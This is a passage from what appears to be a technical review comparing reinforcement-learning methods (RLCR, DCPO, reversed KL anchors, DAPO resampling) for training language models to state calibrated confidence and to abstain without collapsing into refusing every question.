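| GRPO with a correctness reward, asked to state confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR reduced calibration error by almost two thirds and lost less than one point of accuracy. It scored higher than GRPO on three of the five sets and lower on the two from AIME, a difficult school competition. The larger drop, from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 problems, is about two of the 30 problems. But on each of three sets of programming problems, RLCR was 1.3 to 5.3 points less accurate than GRPO. This suggests that joint training can reduce accuracy, but not that the two objectives necessarily conflict.

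The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, so asking for confidence seems by itself to lower accuracy by three points. DCPO avoided this loss, which is an advantage over RLCR even if the theory doesn't explain it.

When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This looks like strong evidence for separating the objectives, but the confidence reward they used may be unsuitable for joint training. It is

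−|c − T|, with T = w × (group accuracy) + (1 − w) × z,

where z is the outcome, as before, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0, this is the absolute penalty from Sahoo's proposal, which can cancel the correctness reward on hard questions. Some of the harm may therefore come from the formula and not from joint training as such.

Tan and colleagues object that this reward isn't a proper score, so a model may not do best by stating its true chance of being right. With w = 0.5, a large group and a true chance of 0.4, the target T is 0.7 when the answer is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. Wrong answers are more common, so the model earns the highest average reward by reporting 0.2, half its true chance. At a true chance of 0.6, it does best by reporting 0.8.

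Using only the group's accuracy as the target (w = 1) would remove this distortion, but the model would then have no reason to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one to the same question. In Ma and colleagues' runs, this target also gave a worse ECE (0.209), so the calculation doesn't predict which version works best in practice. The separation would work equally well with a Brier score, which would answer Tan and colleagues' objection.

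### Putting a price on doubt

The idea of limiting how much doubt a model may express is older than these methods. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers that could ask for hints. The network gave a prediction and a confidence c, and training scored the mixture

c × prediction + (1 − c) × right answer.

The network received the whole answer when its confidence c was 0, so without a penalty for hints it would always report zero confidence. DeVries and Taylor added a penalty of −log c for each hint and adjusted the penalty's weight to keep the total near a set level. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, instead set a coverage target for a classifier that could reject inputs, and added a squared penalty if it accepted too few.

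Either idea could apply to a language model that abstains, but they would behave differently near total abstention. A coverage penalty also depends on the probability of answering, so its gradient shrinks along with the reward's as the model answers less often. The penalty can still prevent a collapse if it is strong enough from the start, because the two gradients shrink together and the larger one still determines whether coverage rises or falls. Suppose each answer loses 0.4 points on average, the target is 40% coverage and the squared penalty has weight 2. The two gradients then cancel at 30% coverage. The same penalty would act very slowly if it were added after a collapse.

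Che and colleagues show that a penalty of −log(probability of answering) pushes the model toward answering with almost constant strength, even as that probability approaches zero. With a weight of 0.01 and the same loss of 0.4 per answer, the penalty would hold the answer rate at about 2.5%.

Neither method specifies which questions the model should answer. For model B at λ = 1, a coverage target of 40% matches the best policy, but at λ = 4.5 the best coverage is zero, so the same target would force the model to make guesses that lower its expected score. Developers therefore need to estimate how many questions are worth answering, which they can do with the forced-answer test.

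### Turning the KL anchor around

The ordinary KL penalty fails when the model in training abstains on almost every question, because it averages over that model's outputs, which by then contain almost no answers. Reversing the direction of the KL averages over the starting model's outputs instead. Since the starting model answers most questions, the penalty grows without limit as the trained model stops answering them.

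In the earlier example, the ordinary anchor allowed the model to abstain almost every time. A reversed anchor of the same strength would hold the answer rate at around 2.2%. About one in six groups of eight would then contain at least one answer, so the model could keep learning from its attempts.

Such a low rate only prevents the loss of all feedback, because a deployed system that always picks the more likely option would still refuse everything. The reversed anchor also pulls the model back towards the starting model's answers, including its false ones. Che and colleagues analysed this anchor mathematically but didn't train a language model with it.

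### Why drawing new groups doesn't help

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples again to keep the model learning. Che and colleagues prove that this resampling does not change how much the reward moves the model, on average, per output generated. If only one group in 125 is useful, ordinary training and resampling both generate 125 groups to get it, but resampling does so within a single training step.

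Resampling also doesn't change the direction in which training moves the model. If the few remaining answers are usually wrong, the useful groups favour abstention, and each step now moves the model further towards it. The KL anchor acts once per step, so resampling also weakens it relative to the number of outputs generated. Che and colleagues confirmed the result by calculating over all possible groups. They couldn't test it on a real model's signals because too many groups were identical from the first step, and the program used up its sampling allowance.

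### The missing comparison

Ma and colleagues compare DCPO with RLCR but don't test abstention rewards. Gao and colleagues compare KARL with a fixed abstention reward but don't test confidence reports. Che and colleagues compare confidence reports with abstention, but on smaller models and different questions. No study tests all these fixes on the same model and questions, so we can't rank the fixes from their results.

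A fair comparison would apply Chow's threshold to the models that state a confidence, so that their results can be counted as right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, like those of the other models. It would use several penalties and repeated runs, and force each model to answer the questions it declined. Che and colleagues' mixture of easy and hard questions would be a good test set because a fixed abstention reward is known to fail on it at λ = 4.5. The comparison should also include a fixed reward with a mild penalty of about 0.3, the simplest alternative to KARL.
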